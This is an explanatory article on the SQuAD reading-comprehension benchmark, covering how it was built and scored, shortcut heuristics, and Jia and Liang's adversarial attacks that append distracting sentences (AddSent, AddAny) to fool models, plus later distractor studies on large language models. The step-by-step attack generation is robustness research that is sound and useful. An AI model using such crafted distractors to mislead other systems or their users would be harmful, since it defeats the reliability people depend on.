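# Percy Liang on brittle reading comprehension: SQuAD, adversarial SQuAD and SQuAD 2.0

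## How SQuAD was built and scored, and how shortcuts could earn marks

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a passage of text. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with their answers. Pranav Rajpurkar, Jian Zhang, Konstantin Lopyrev and Percy Liang released it at Stanford University in June 2016, and it soon became one of the most widely used tests of machine reading. In 2017 Robin Jia and Liang showed that adding one sentence to a passage could fool the systems that scored well on SQuAD. In 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released a harder version, SQuAD 2.0, in which many questions have no answer.

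Liang joined Stanford in 2012, after degrees from MIT and Berkeley and a postdoctoral year at Google, according to AI Frontiers' *Percy Liang Is Teaching Machines to Read*. Schmidt Sciences' *Percy Liang* lists two research goals: making machine learning more robust, fair and interpretable, and developing computers that people can talk to in ordinary language. Two funders with an interest in AI safety have supported him. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, gave $255,160 for *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*. In the proposal, Liang argued that most systems cannot detect when their assumptions have failed, and so keep predicting. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* describes a May 2017 grant of $1,337,600 over four years for work on AI safety and alignment by Liang and about three graduate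 students. The planned topics included robustness to adversarial attacks and "knowing what you don't know", and Liang expected to spend about a fifth of his research time on them. Those topics are close to the two later SQuAD papers, but the papers credit other funders. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang thank the US National Science Foundation, Facebook AI Research and Microsoft. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang thank Facebook and the National Science Foundation.

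### Making the dataset

In early 2016, anyone who wanted to train a neural network to read had to choose between good questions and plentiful ones. MCTest had 660 stories written by crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), each with four multiple-choice questions, for a total of 2,640. Many of the questions needed common sense, but a neural network learns little from so few examples. The CNN/Daily Mail set had 1.4 million items because a program could make them by blanking out a name in a summary of a news article. The system then had to use the article to fill in the name. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) called such sets "semi-synthetic" and cited an analysis by Danqi Chen and colleagues, who had found that the CNN/Daily Mail items needed less reasoning than people had thought and that systems were already close to the best achievable score. Within a year,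 researchers would examine SQuAD in a similar way.

The Stanford group took the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank (a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page), drew 536 at random, and kept 23,215 paragraphs of at least 500 characters. Crowdworkers in the United States and Canada, paid $9 an hour, spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting each answer in the text. They produced 107,785 questions. In SQuAD 1.0 and the revised 1.1, every question has an answer in the paragraph, and every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words. A system gets no list of options, so it has to choose among all the spans in the paragraph, and a 150-word paragraph contains 11,325 of them.

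The group wanted to keep workers from turning sentences in the paragraph into questions, so it told them to use their own words, put a reminder above every paragraph, and disabled copying and pasting. Rajpurkar (2017), in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, wrote that simple string matching would often fail as a result. To see what answering the questions required, the group labelled 192 of them by hand, placing some in more than one category. Of these, 33.3% used synonyms of words in the paragraph, 64.1% had a different sentence structure from the sentence with the answer, and 13.6% required reading more than one sentence.

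The group split the articles at random, with 80% for training, 10% for development (the questions on which teams check their work) and 10% for the test, which they kept secret. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) describe the testing procedure in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*. A team uploads its program to CodaLab, an online platform for reproducible experiments, and shows that it runs on the development questions. The organisers then run the same program on the hidden questions. This stops a team from tuning its system to the test answers. It doesn't protect against shortcuts, because the same kind of worker wrote the hidden questions under the same instructions, so a trick that works on the public questions will also work on the hidden ones.

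### Exact match and F1

Two people who agree on an answer may still highlight different words, so the group collected at least two more answers to every development and test question to serve as reference answers. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of a system's answers that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

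Rajpurkar and colleagues mention one pair of answers that shows the difference: "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". Suppose a system gives the longer phrase and the reference is the shorter. The two are not identical, so the answer scores 0 on EM. For F1, drop "the" and count. The system gave four words, and two of them are in the reference, so precision is 2/4. The reference has two words and the system found both, so recall is 2/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

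F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

When a question has several reference answers, a response gets the score of its best match, and the reported score is the average over all questions. One worker's answers, scored this way against the other workers' answers, reached 86.8 F1 on the version 1.0 test set.

A score of this kind depends only on the words a system outputs, so two systems with the same F1 may reach their answers in different ways, and one may fail on a kind of question that the other handles well. Liang has also criticized averages more broadly. In an interview that appears in Kumar's *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (2016) but dates from after 2017, he said that average accuracy "is not a good interface for AI safety", and asked what anyone should do with a system that is 80 percent reliable.

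### The first baseline

The group's own system was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted clues. It could select only spans that a grammar parser marked as complete phrases, which ruled out 22.7% of the correct answers on the development questions. Its 180 million clues included the number of words shared by the question and the sentence, the length of the span, pairings such as "cause" in the question with "under" beside the answer, and the grammatical path from a shared word to the span. It scored 51.0 F1 and 40.4 EM on the test set, compared with about 20 F1 for a cruder method that only counted overlapping words.

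The model chose the right sentence in 79.3% of cases. Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that most of the difficulty was in finding the exact span within the sentence. The figure can also be read less favorably, since a model that knew little beyond word pairs and grammatical paths could find the right sentence that often. The model did best on dates, where there are few candidates of the right kind, with 72.1 F1, and worst on verb phrases, with 31.2. People scored 93.9 on dates and 82.4 on verb phrases.

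The group's more telling test measured what they called syntactic divergence, the difference in grammatical structure between a question and the sentence that answers it. The method starts from a word that both contain and traces the grammatical links from it to "who" or "what" in the question, and to the answer in the sentence. The divergence is the smallest number of links, across all shared words, that one must delete or insert to turn one route into the other. "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" and "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak" have a divergence of 0, because the routes are the same and the method ignores the change of verb. The divergence is 6 between a question about the impact of the high school movement on "the presence of skilled workers" and a sentence containing "there was an increase in skilled workers".

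The model's F1 fell as divergence rose, while the human score stayed level. Rajpurkar and colleagues took this as a sign that "deep understanding is not distracted by superficial differences", and suggested that the size of such a drop could show whether a model generalises in the right way. The 2016 paper therefore already contained the idea that a single average was not enough, well before any system was good enough to make the question urgent.

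### Readers that choose two words

Neural networks overtook the baseline within months. Wang and Jiang (2016) described one of the early ones in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*. Their network reads the paragraph word by word and, at each word, weighs the words of the question by how well they match it. It scored 68.2 F1 on the development questions when it picked the answer's words one at a time, and 71.2 when it picked only a start word and an end word and took everything from one to the other as the answer. The second design can also search for the best span, by multiplying the probability of each start word by the probability of an end word given that start and choosing the span with the highest product. Using this search, limited to spans of at most 15 words, and combining several networks, Wang and Jiang reached 77.0 F1 and 67.9 EM on the hidden test.

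Choosing a start word and an end word became the usual way to pick an answer, and pretrained models kept that design. Wang and Jiang's network began with ready-made numerical representations of single words, but learned everything about how words combine from SQuAD's 87,599 training questions. A pretrained model has already trained on general text before it trains on SQuAD. For *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google took books and Wikipedia articles totalling 3.3 billion words, selected 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained a network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. They then trained the whole network further on SQuAD, adding only two lists of numbers, one for scoring each word as a possible start and one for scoring it as a possible end. The model answers with the span whose two scores have the highest sum. Answers took the same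 form and were marked the same way as before, and a group of these models, with some extra training on another set of questions, scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD 1.1.

### Answers without reading

One SQuAD question is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" One sentence in the accompanying paragraph says that builders were busy on many palaces and churches, and the next gives examples with dates in brackets: Krasinski Palace (1677-1683), Wilanow Palace (1677-1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692). A person connects the two sentences and understands that the dates are years of construction. A program can get full marks without making that connection, because "when" calls for a date and 1688-1692 is the one right beside the church's name.

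The example comes from *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017), which tested how well this shallow heuristic could perform. Its first model used little else. The model took the expected answer type from the question ("when", "how many", or the noun after "what" or "which") and scored every span of up to ten words for its fit to that type. It then added a second score for question words within 5, 10 and 20 words of the span. It ignored word order. On the development questions it got 56.2 F1 and 43.8 EM, ahead of the Stanford baseline, which used 180 million features.

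Their next system, FastQA, used a recurrent network, which does take word order into account. They left out the elaborate machinery with which most systems of the time compared question and paragraph word by word. Instead they attached two signals to each word of the paragraph. One was a plain flag for whether the word also occurs in the question. The other was a graded version that gave more weight to words rare in the paragraph and allowed for near-synonyms. Weissenborn and colleagues added the parts one at a time and scored each stage on the development questions:

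| System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type and keyword matching, no word order | 43.8 | 56.2 |
| Recurrent network, no keyword signals | 48.7 | 58.2 |
| The same network with the plain flag | 62.3 | 71.8 |
| The same network with both signals | 65.5 | 74.9 |
| FastQA, complete | 67.8 | 76.3 |
| FastQA with a word-by-word comparison layer (FastQAExt) | 70.3 | 78.5 |

The flag alone added 13.6 points of F1. On the hidden test set, FastQA scored 77.1 F1 and 68.4 EM, close behind the best single system then on the leaderboard (77.9 and 69.5). The extended version beat that system with 78.9 and 70.8.

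Weissenborn and colleagues then examined a sample of FastQA's answers. The heuristic would also have given 44 of the 50 correct answers, and 35 of the 55 errors came directly from applying it. When asked what religion the Yuan discouraged to support Buddhism, FastQA answered "Tibetan", from the phrase "Tibetan Buddhism", although the same sentence says that Taoism endured persecution from the Yuan government. The researchers concluded that FastQA, and probably other systems with similar scores, "mostly learn a simple context/type matching heuristic".

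The errors support that conclusion better than the correct answers do. A careful reader would also pick the dates beside the church's name, so getting that answer right proves little about how the system found it, but no careful reader would answer "Tibetan". The evidence that other systems work the same way is weaker, since it rests on similar scores and nobody had inspected those systems' answers in the same way. The model that only matched types and keywords also scored about 20 points below the best systems of the day, and Weissenborn and colleagues themselves took that gap to show that word order and sentence structure matter. Their point about the labels in the 2016 paper does seem secure. A question may differ from its answer sentence in wording and structure, and a person may need two sentences to understand it fully, but a program can still find the answer from a date and a name.

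In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) later tested BiDAF, a well-known neural reading model, on shortened SQuAD questions. BiDAF scored 77.2 F1 on the full development questions, 44.6 with only the first four words, 25.0 with two words and 14.9 with one. The average question has about twelve words, so BiDAF kept more than half its score with a third of the question. They also found that 76.3% of the answers lie in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. BiDAF scored 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the others. It scored 45.2 on the 15.7% of questions that neither shortcut covered. Part of that last drop comes from how the questions were selected, because BiDAF's failures on shortened questions helped decide which ones counted as hard.

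Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, gave systems only the question or only the passage on five benchmarks, including SQuAD. These systems often did surprisingly well, but SQuAD and the CNN set appeared better constructed than the other three. However, this test could not detect the heuristic of Weissenborn and colleagues, which matches an answer type and some keywords. That heuristic needs both the question and the passage, so a system that used nothing else would fail if either were missing, just as a system that understood the passage would. To tell the two apart, someone had to write passages in which the best match for the question was the wrong answer.

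## The 2017 test with distracting sentences

Robin Jia and Percy Liang wrote a program that produces such passages and presented the results at a conference in Copenhagen in September 2017. By then, the best system on SQuAD had an F1 score of 84.7, compared with 91.2 for humans. Jia and Liang doubted that a system with a score this close to the human one understood text nearly as well as people do. They cited the heuristic of Weissenborn and colleagues and tested whether published systems had learned much beyond it.

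One of their examples uses a paragraph about Super Bowl 50. The question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph says that John Elway won that game at 38. BiDAF answered correctly. Jia and Liang then added this sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean. The added sentence is about a different man, number and game, so a person would have no reason to change the answer.

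To turn such cases into a score, Jia and Liang defined an adversary, A, as a procedure that takes a paragraph p, a question q and its answer a, and returns an altered version of the three. Some adversaries also consult the system under test, f. If v is the F1 score on a single question, the two measures are:

Standard accuracy = average of v((p, q, a), f) over the test questions

Adversarial accuracy = average of v(A(p, q, a, f), f) over the same questions

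The second number is meaningful only if a person would still judge the given answer correct after the change, and if the altered example stays close to the original. Without the first condition, a system could be marked wrong for a correct answer. Jia and Liang did not define closeness exactly, but in practice they added one sentence.

### Overstability

Computer vision researchers could already fool image classifiers by adding noise too faint for people to see. A classifier that changes its label because of this noise is oversensitive. The equivalent test for text would be to paraphrase the passage and check that the answer stays the same, but programs in 2017 could not paraphrase reliably, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

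Jia and Liang made use of that difficulty. They compared "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which shares most of its words but states a different fact. A system that treats the second sentence as evidence about Tesla has the opposite fault to the image classifier's. Jia and Liang called this fault overstability, meaning that the system fails to detect that a small change of wording has changed the meaning.

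Jia and Liang added the new sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the original text unchanged. Putting it in the middle might have separated a pronoun from the name it refers to, and putting it at the start would have displaced the topic sentence.

### How AddSent writes a sentence

The main adversary, AddSent, works in four steps. Jia and Liang illustrate them with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

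1. The program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with a neighbouring word in GloVe, a set of numerical word representations in which words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
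2. It chooses a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang had sorted answers into 26 types and written a fake answer for each. Here the language software had tagged the real answer only as a proper noun, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
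4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence independently. Three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences for a question. AddSent tries the system on each of them and counts only the worst result. If the program finds no word to change, or the workers reject every version, the question stays as it was.

AddOneSent uses the same approved sentences but picks one at random. It needs no access to the system, and every system is tested on the same sentence.

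AddAny ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions repeatedly, trying 20 other common words and every word of the question at each one. It keeps the word that most lowers the system's expected F1, calculated from the probabilities the system assigns to possible answers. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. A variant, AddCommon, uses only common words.

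### The scores

Jia and Liang developed the method on four systems, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and of Wang and Jiang's Match-LSTM. (An ensemble combines several trained copies of a model.) They then tried it on twelve other systems. SQuAD's test questions were secret, so they drew 1,000 questions at random from its development set. The table gives F1 scores for some of the systems, for all sixteen together, and for crowdworkers.

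| | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 |
| Stanford's 2016 baseline | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Average of all sixteen | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

All sixteen systems did much worse with the distracting sentences. ReasoNet, the best on ordinary questions, beat the 2016 baseline by about 31 points on those questions but by only 16 under AddSent, losing roughly half of what neural networks had gained in a year. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best on the adversarial test. Jia and Liang guessed that a layer linking distant parts of the paragraph helped them, but did not test this.

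AddAny brought the four development systems down from 75.7 to 6.7. AddCommon, which isn't designed to overlap with the question, brought them down to 46.1. Overstability explains the AddCommon result less well. A system that changes a correct answer because of ten unrelated words is reacting to noise, which is closer to the image classifier's fault.

People also lost 13.1 points under AddSent, but most of that comes from how AddSent is scored. It takes the worst result over as many as five versions of a question, and people make careless mistakes. If workers got any given question wrong 5% of the time, whatever the added sentence said, the chance of at least one mistake in five versions would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. AddOneSent is a fairer comparison because it gives people one attempt, as the original test does. People lost 3.4 points under AddOneSent, while the sixteen systems lost 28.8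 on average.

When one of the four main systems had been exactly right and then failed under AddSent, it took its new answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases, compared with 27.3% for people. To check whether the added sentences actually answered the questions, Jia and Liang read 100 that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. They found only one that could count as an answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

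They then compared the questions that the systems still got right with those they now got wrong. In 41.5% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes, the question and the original paragraph shared an exact sequence of four words, compared with 21.0% of its failures. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of successes and 11.8% of failures. AddSent always changes at least one word, which in a short question can remove most of the added sentence's resemblance to the question. Both patterns fit a system that picks the sentence most like the question, and so keeps the right answer when the original passage matches better than the added sentence.

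AddSent's sentences exploited a weakness that the systems shared, so those that fooled one system tended to fool others. Sentences chosen against the single Match-LSTM brought the BiDAF ensemble down to 39.1, lower than the 46.9 it scored with random approved sentences. Much of the effect of AddAny's word strings depended on the system they were built against. The BiDAF ensemble scored 2.7 with strings built against it, but 60.9 with strings built against the single Match-LSTM.

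### Training on the distracting sentences

An obvious remedy is to train a system on such sentences. Paying crowdworkers to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so Jia and Liang ran only the three automatic steps. They trained the single BiDAF model from scratch on the original questions plus the uncorrected examples, and a second copy on the original questions alone.

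The extra training raised the model's F1 under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4 and lowered its score on normal questions by less than a point. Jia and Liang then changed the attack by putting the distracting sentence at the front of the paragraph and using new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" where the old list had "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored only 39.2 on this version, compared with 34.3 for the ordinary model. They concluded that the retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the drop, but it does show that the model had not learned to check whether a sentence was about the right person or event.

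Pretrained models had a related problem. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, trained BERT only on examples that resemble a normal question but differ in meaning, taken from AddSent and from the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. It scored 77.8 F1 on new examples of this kind, compared with 48.8 for a copy trained on ordinary SQuAD questions. But it scored only 26.4, compared with 73.1, on examples where synonyms were swapped in and the meaning stayed the same. The training had reduced overstability but made the model badly oversensitive. Some of the drop on the synonym examples may have a simpler cause, since the researchers noticed that most of their models had learned to reply "unanswerable" as a strategy.

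### Bowman's objection

Samuel Bowman of New York University was a co-author of Ruminating Reader, one of the sixteen systems, whose score fell from 78.8 to 37.4. He accepted the 2017 result but objected to how other researchers had used it. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he used "underclaiming" to mean scholarly claims that make the best current systems look less capable than they are. The systems of 2017 had learned to read from SQuAD alone, and pretrained models replaced them within about a year. Later papers kept citing their failures without saying which systems had failed. Bowman's main example is a 2020 paper in which Tal Linzen used the result to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". He also names a review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), in which Han Xu and colleagues described the sixteen systems as "state-of-art"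 almost a year after BERT appeared.

Bowman set the best of the 2017 systems beside two pretrained models, BERT and its 2019 successor XLNet, both in their smaller "base" versions:

| F1 | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The scores for the newer models come from *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020), in which Zhou, Nie and colleagues trained each model ten times from different random starting points. After they adjusted for the size of the test sets, BERT's results varied 2.6 times as much on AddSent as on ordinary SQuAD, and XLNet's 1.8 times as much. A single run on AddSent is therefore an unreliable way to rank two models.

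Bowman is right about the citations. Two years of progress had cut the shortfall from a perfect score under AddSent from 61 points to 31, and anyone who quoted the 2017 average as a fact about BERT was badly wrong. But his table also shows that later systems still had the weakness Jia and Liang found. XLNet lost 20 points under AddSent. Under AddOneSent it lost 12, while people had lost 3.4. It was about 4 points behind the crowdworkers of 2017 on ordinary questions, and 12 behind when one random distracting sentence was added.

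ELECTRA, a pretrained model from 2020, lost a similar amount. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, found that its base version's exact match fell from 85.5 to 68.9. When they included AddSent examples in its training, it scored 88.4 under AddSent. Similar training had brought BiDAF to 70.4 in 2017, but its score fell when the distracting sentences were moved and given different fake answers.

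Bowman also doubted test sets made of examples that some target model gets wrong. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a collection of its own mistakes, and similar models will do badly too, however capable they are, so he called absolute scores on such sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". His examples were data sets whose writers try questions on a live model until it fails, and he did not name Jia and Liang at this point.

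How far Bowman's concern applies to the 2017 test depends on the adversary. AddAny is close to what he describes, because it searches for words until the system's answer scores zero. The resulting score of 6.7 shows that such words are easy to find, but it is little evidence of how well the systems read. AddSent selects less. It picks the worst of a few sentences for each system, but it keeps every question in the average, including those the system still answers correctly and those with no added sentence. The concern barely applies to AddOneSent, which doesn't choose sentences based on whether a model fails on them, and the systems still lost 28.8 points on that test.

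AddOneSent is still a deliberate trap. Its sentences resemble the question far more closely than most Wikipedia sentences do, so the 46.6 score doesn't show how often the systems would fail on ordinary text. The score is more useful for comparing the systems with people, who read the same sentences and mostly ignored them. Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether better ones exist, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Jia and Liang name the sixteen systems they tested and describe their adversaries in full, and most of what Bowman complained about happened when others cited their paper.

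### Two studies from 2026

Language models now often work from search results and long documents, so researchers still test them with distracting text, though usually not with AddSent. In *Lost in the Noise* (January 2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues tested seven models from 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on eleven sets of tasks. They added either random material or a "hard negative", a text that a language model wrote to fit the particular question without helping to answer it.

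The result closest to Jia and Liang's comes from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 without added text, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with a hard negative. Its score fell much less on competition mathematics, from 87.7 to 83.2. Lee and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all eleven sets using the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. Hard negatives cut the seven models' averages by between 30% and 81%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell 38%, compared with 29% using an ordinary mean.

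In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang tested distracting text that did not resemble the question. In July 2026 they put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks and tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both from 2026. GPT-5.5's average on each benchmark changed by at most 0.9 points and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1, but individual answers were much less steady. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 26.2 points on the tenth of questions that the nonsense hurt most, even after a correction for chance variation, and GPT-5.5's fell by 10.0. Gains on other questions offset most of this loss in the average. In these tests, both models answered without step-by-step reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 a little reasoning, it became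 about as steady as GPT-5.5, but some questions still went from right to wrong.

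## The 2018 scores above the human level

In January 2018, four months after Jia and Liang presented their adversarial results, two companies passed the human exact-match score on the ordinary SQuAD test. Microsoft Research Asia had entered a system called r-net+, and the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba had entered SLQA+. Stanford University's leaderboard lists these scores on the 9,533 hidden questions of SQuAD 1.1:

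| | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, r-net+ (3 January) | 82.650 | 88.493 |
| Alibaba, SLQA+ (5 January) | 82.440 | 88.607 |
| People | 82.304 | 91.221 |

Alibaba's system beat the human EM score by 13 questions and Microsoft's by 33. A score of about 82% on a test of this length has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so a fresh set of questions could easily have reversed either result. Both systems were ensembles, and the companies' single models scored below the human EM that month, at 79.9 (Microsoft) and 80.4 (Alibaba).

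People were still 2.6 to 2.7 points ahead on F1. An exact answer earns full marks on both exact match and F1, so their lead came from partial credit for inexact answers. People's inexact answers earned about half of the available F1 credit ((91.2 − 82.3) / (100 − 82.3) ≈ 0.50) and the two systems' earned about a third, which means people's were closer to the reference answer on average.

Alibaba announced that it had come first. Seung Lee (2018) reported in The Mercury News that Microsoft's score became final a day after Alibaba's, although the leaderboard gives Microsoft's entry the earlier date.

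### The headlines and the test

Bloomberg published *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* on 15 January 2018. Newsweek's headline that day, which Andy Boyd of the University of Houston later cited, was "Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans, Putting Millions of Jobs at Risk". Both Bloomberg and Lee wrote that the test asks for exact answers to more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, which is mostly training material. The test makes up less than a tenth of it.

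The task was also much narrower than the headlines suggested, because the answer always appeared word for word in the paragraph. James Vincent of the technology site The Verge gave the example "Whose authority did Luther's theology oppose?", where the paragraph says that Luther's theology "challenged the authority and office of the Pope". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of deep learning, objected in a post on the day of the headlines that the test showed only that machines can highlight relevant passages. The Next Web reproduced his post. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2018) rejected the claim that computers were getting better than humans at reading and called the result "an academic milestone not a practical one".

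### How Stanford made the human score

The human level came from crowdworkers. In the 2016 paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected extra reference answers partly to get "an indication of human performance". They asked workers to select the shortest span that answered each question, recommended a speed of five questions every two minutes, and paid $9 an hour, which works out at 24 seconds and six cents a question. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one of these workers found no answer in the paragraph, even though the person who wrote the question had marked one.

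The group calculated the human score by marking one worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers. This put people at a disadvantage. If a question had three answers, a system could match any of them, but the worker could match only the other two. Workers could reasonably start or end an answer at different words, so an extra reference answer made a match more likely, and a lead of 13 questions is small enough for this to matter.

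When Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford released SQuAD 2.0 later in 2018, they too wrote that the older figure probably underestimated human accuracy, because it came from a single person's answers. For the new version, they collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote.

Yoav Goldberg, a natural language processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told The Verge that the group had measured human performance to check the quality of the dataset, not to measure what people can do. He added that workers paid a few cents a question may not have done their best. He blamed the media and company publicists for treating a tool for machine learning researchers as a school test.

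Goldberg is right about the purpose of the test, but the organisers had themselves encouraged the comparison with humans that companies made in their announcements. The human score was at the top of their leaderboard. In April 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote about the student teams and companies competing on SQuAD, and described "rivaling human-level performance" as a challenge that was still open.

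In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested how well careful people do on SQuAD. The graduate students and postdocs among them answered about 1,000 development questions. Each first answered 500 practice questions and compared the results with the reference answers, which taught them, for instance, how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes. They averaged 95.1 F1, almost 4 points above the crowdworkers and 6.5 above Alibaba's system.

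This kind of practice seems fair, because the systems had learned the same conventions from 87,599 training questions. Software did not match practised people until May 2019, when XLNet scored 95.1 on the hidden test.

### What Liang and Rajpurkar said

Liang and Rajpurkar spoke to The Verge that January, and neither claimed that the systems could read. Rajpurkar said that many of the models find answers by matching patterns. Liang said that if the question is when someone was born, the algorithm will detect the word "when" and look for dates in the passage. He compared such a system to a student who gets good marks without "recognizing any of the subject material".

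The evidence behind this comparison came from older systems. Weissenborn and colleagues had inspected the answers of one network from 2016, and Jia and Liang had published their sixteen results before r-net+ and SLQA+ existed. Liang was therefore extrapolating when he applied the description to the January systems. The extrapolation was reasonable because every system he had tested with distracting sentences had failed badly.

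He also said that SQuAD questions are much easier than those on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and easier even than elementary school reading exercises, which often ask why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise. A span from the paragraph seldom answers such questions well. The group had already acknowledged in its 2016 paper that questions with span answers are more constrained than the interpretative ones in advanced standardized tests. It accepted the limit partly because a program can easily grade span answers.

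Rajpurkar also defended the result, saying that before SQuAD nobody could have said definitively that computers would ever match people on factual questions about Wikipedia. Leaderboard scores did rise quickly. In August 2016 the best of Wang and Jiang's first entries had an EM of 60.5, and r-net+ scored 22 points higher less than a year and a half later. Goldberg criticized the coverage but was impressed by how quickly deep learning had overtaken earlier methods.

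Liang expected the systems to be "really useful" in practice, a more generous view than Full Fact's. Alibaba said it already used the technology to help answer customers' questions, and a program that finds the right phrase in a long document can save a lawyer or a doctor time whether or not it understands the phrase. Liang treated understanding as a separate question and thought harder tests were the way forward.

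### The leaderboards after January 2018

People kept their lead on F1 for another eight months, until Microsoft Research Asia's nlnet ensemble scored 91.7 on 26 September 2018. Google's BERT followed nine days later with 93.2. Later gains on SQuAD 1.1 were small. XLNet reached 95.1 in May 2019 and LUKE 95.4 in April 2020. ANNA, from the South Korean company LG, reached 95.7 on 24 July 2021, with an EM of 90.6, and is the last system to have taken first place.

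Systems passed the human scores on SQuAD 2.0 sooner than they had on the original SQuAD, even though the new version was harder. The first entries on its leaderboard are dated 30 May 2018. By 20 March 2019, an ensemble built on BERT had scored 87.1 EM and 89.5 F1, above the human scores of 86.8 and just under 89.5. The last system to take first place was IE-Net, from a laboratory of the Japanese company Ricoh, with 90.9 EM and 93.2 F1 on 4 June 2021.

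Teams kept submitting for a while without beating the top score. As of May 2024, the newest entries on either leaderboard were three SQuAD 2.0 submissions from September 2023, all below the human score. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, last checked the leaderboard's code in March 2025, it had not changed since 13 October 2023. The strongest models of recent years are missing, so the final rankings show what systems trained for SQuAD could do in 2021.

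### New questions and other kinds of text

A high score on a famous test can mislead in two ways, and they call for different remedies. One is overfitting to the test. Although Stanford kept the questions secret, teams saw their scores, and over several years a field that keeps whatever raises the score may end up with systems that suit those 9,533 questions and no others. The other is that a system may have learned to answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and do much worse on other text. Miller and colleagues separated the two by writing the difference between a system's error on the old test, S, and on a new one, S′, as a sum:

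L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

Here L is the error, and D and D′ are the wider pools of possible questions that the two tests come from. The first bracket is overfitting to the old test, the second is the effect of changing the kind of text, and the third is chance variation in the new sample.

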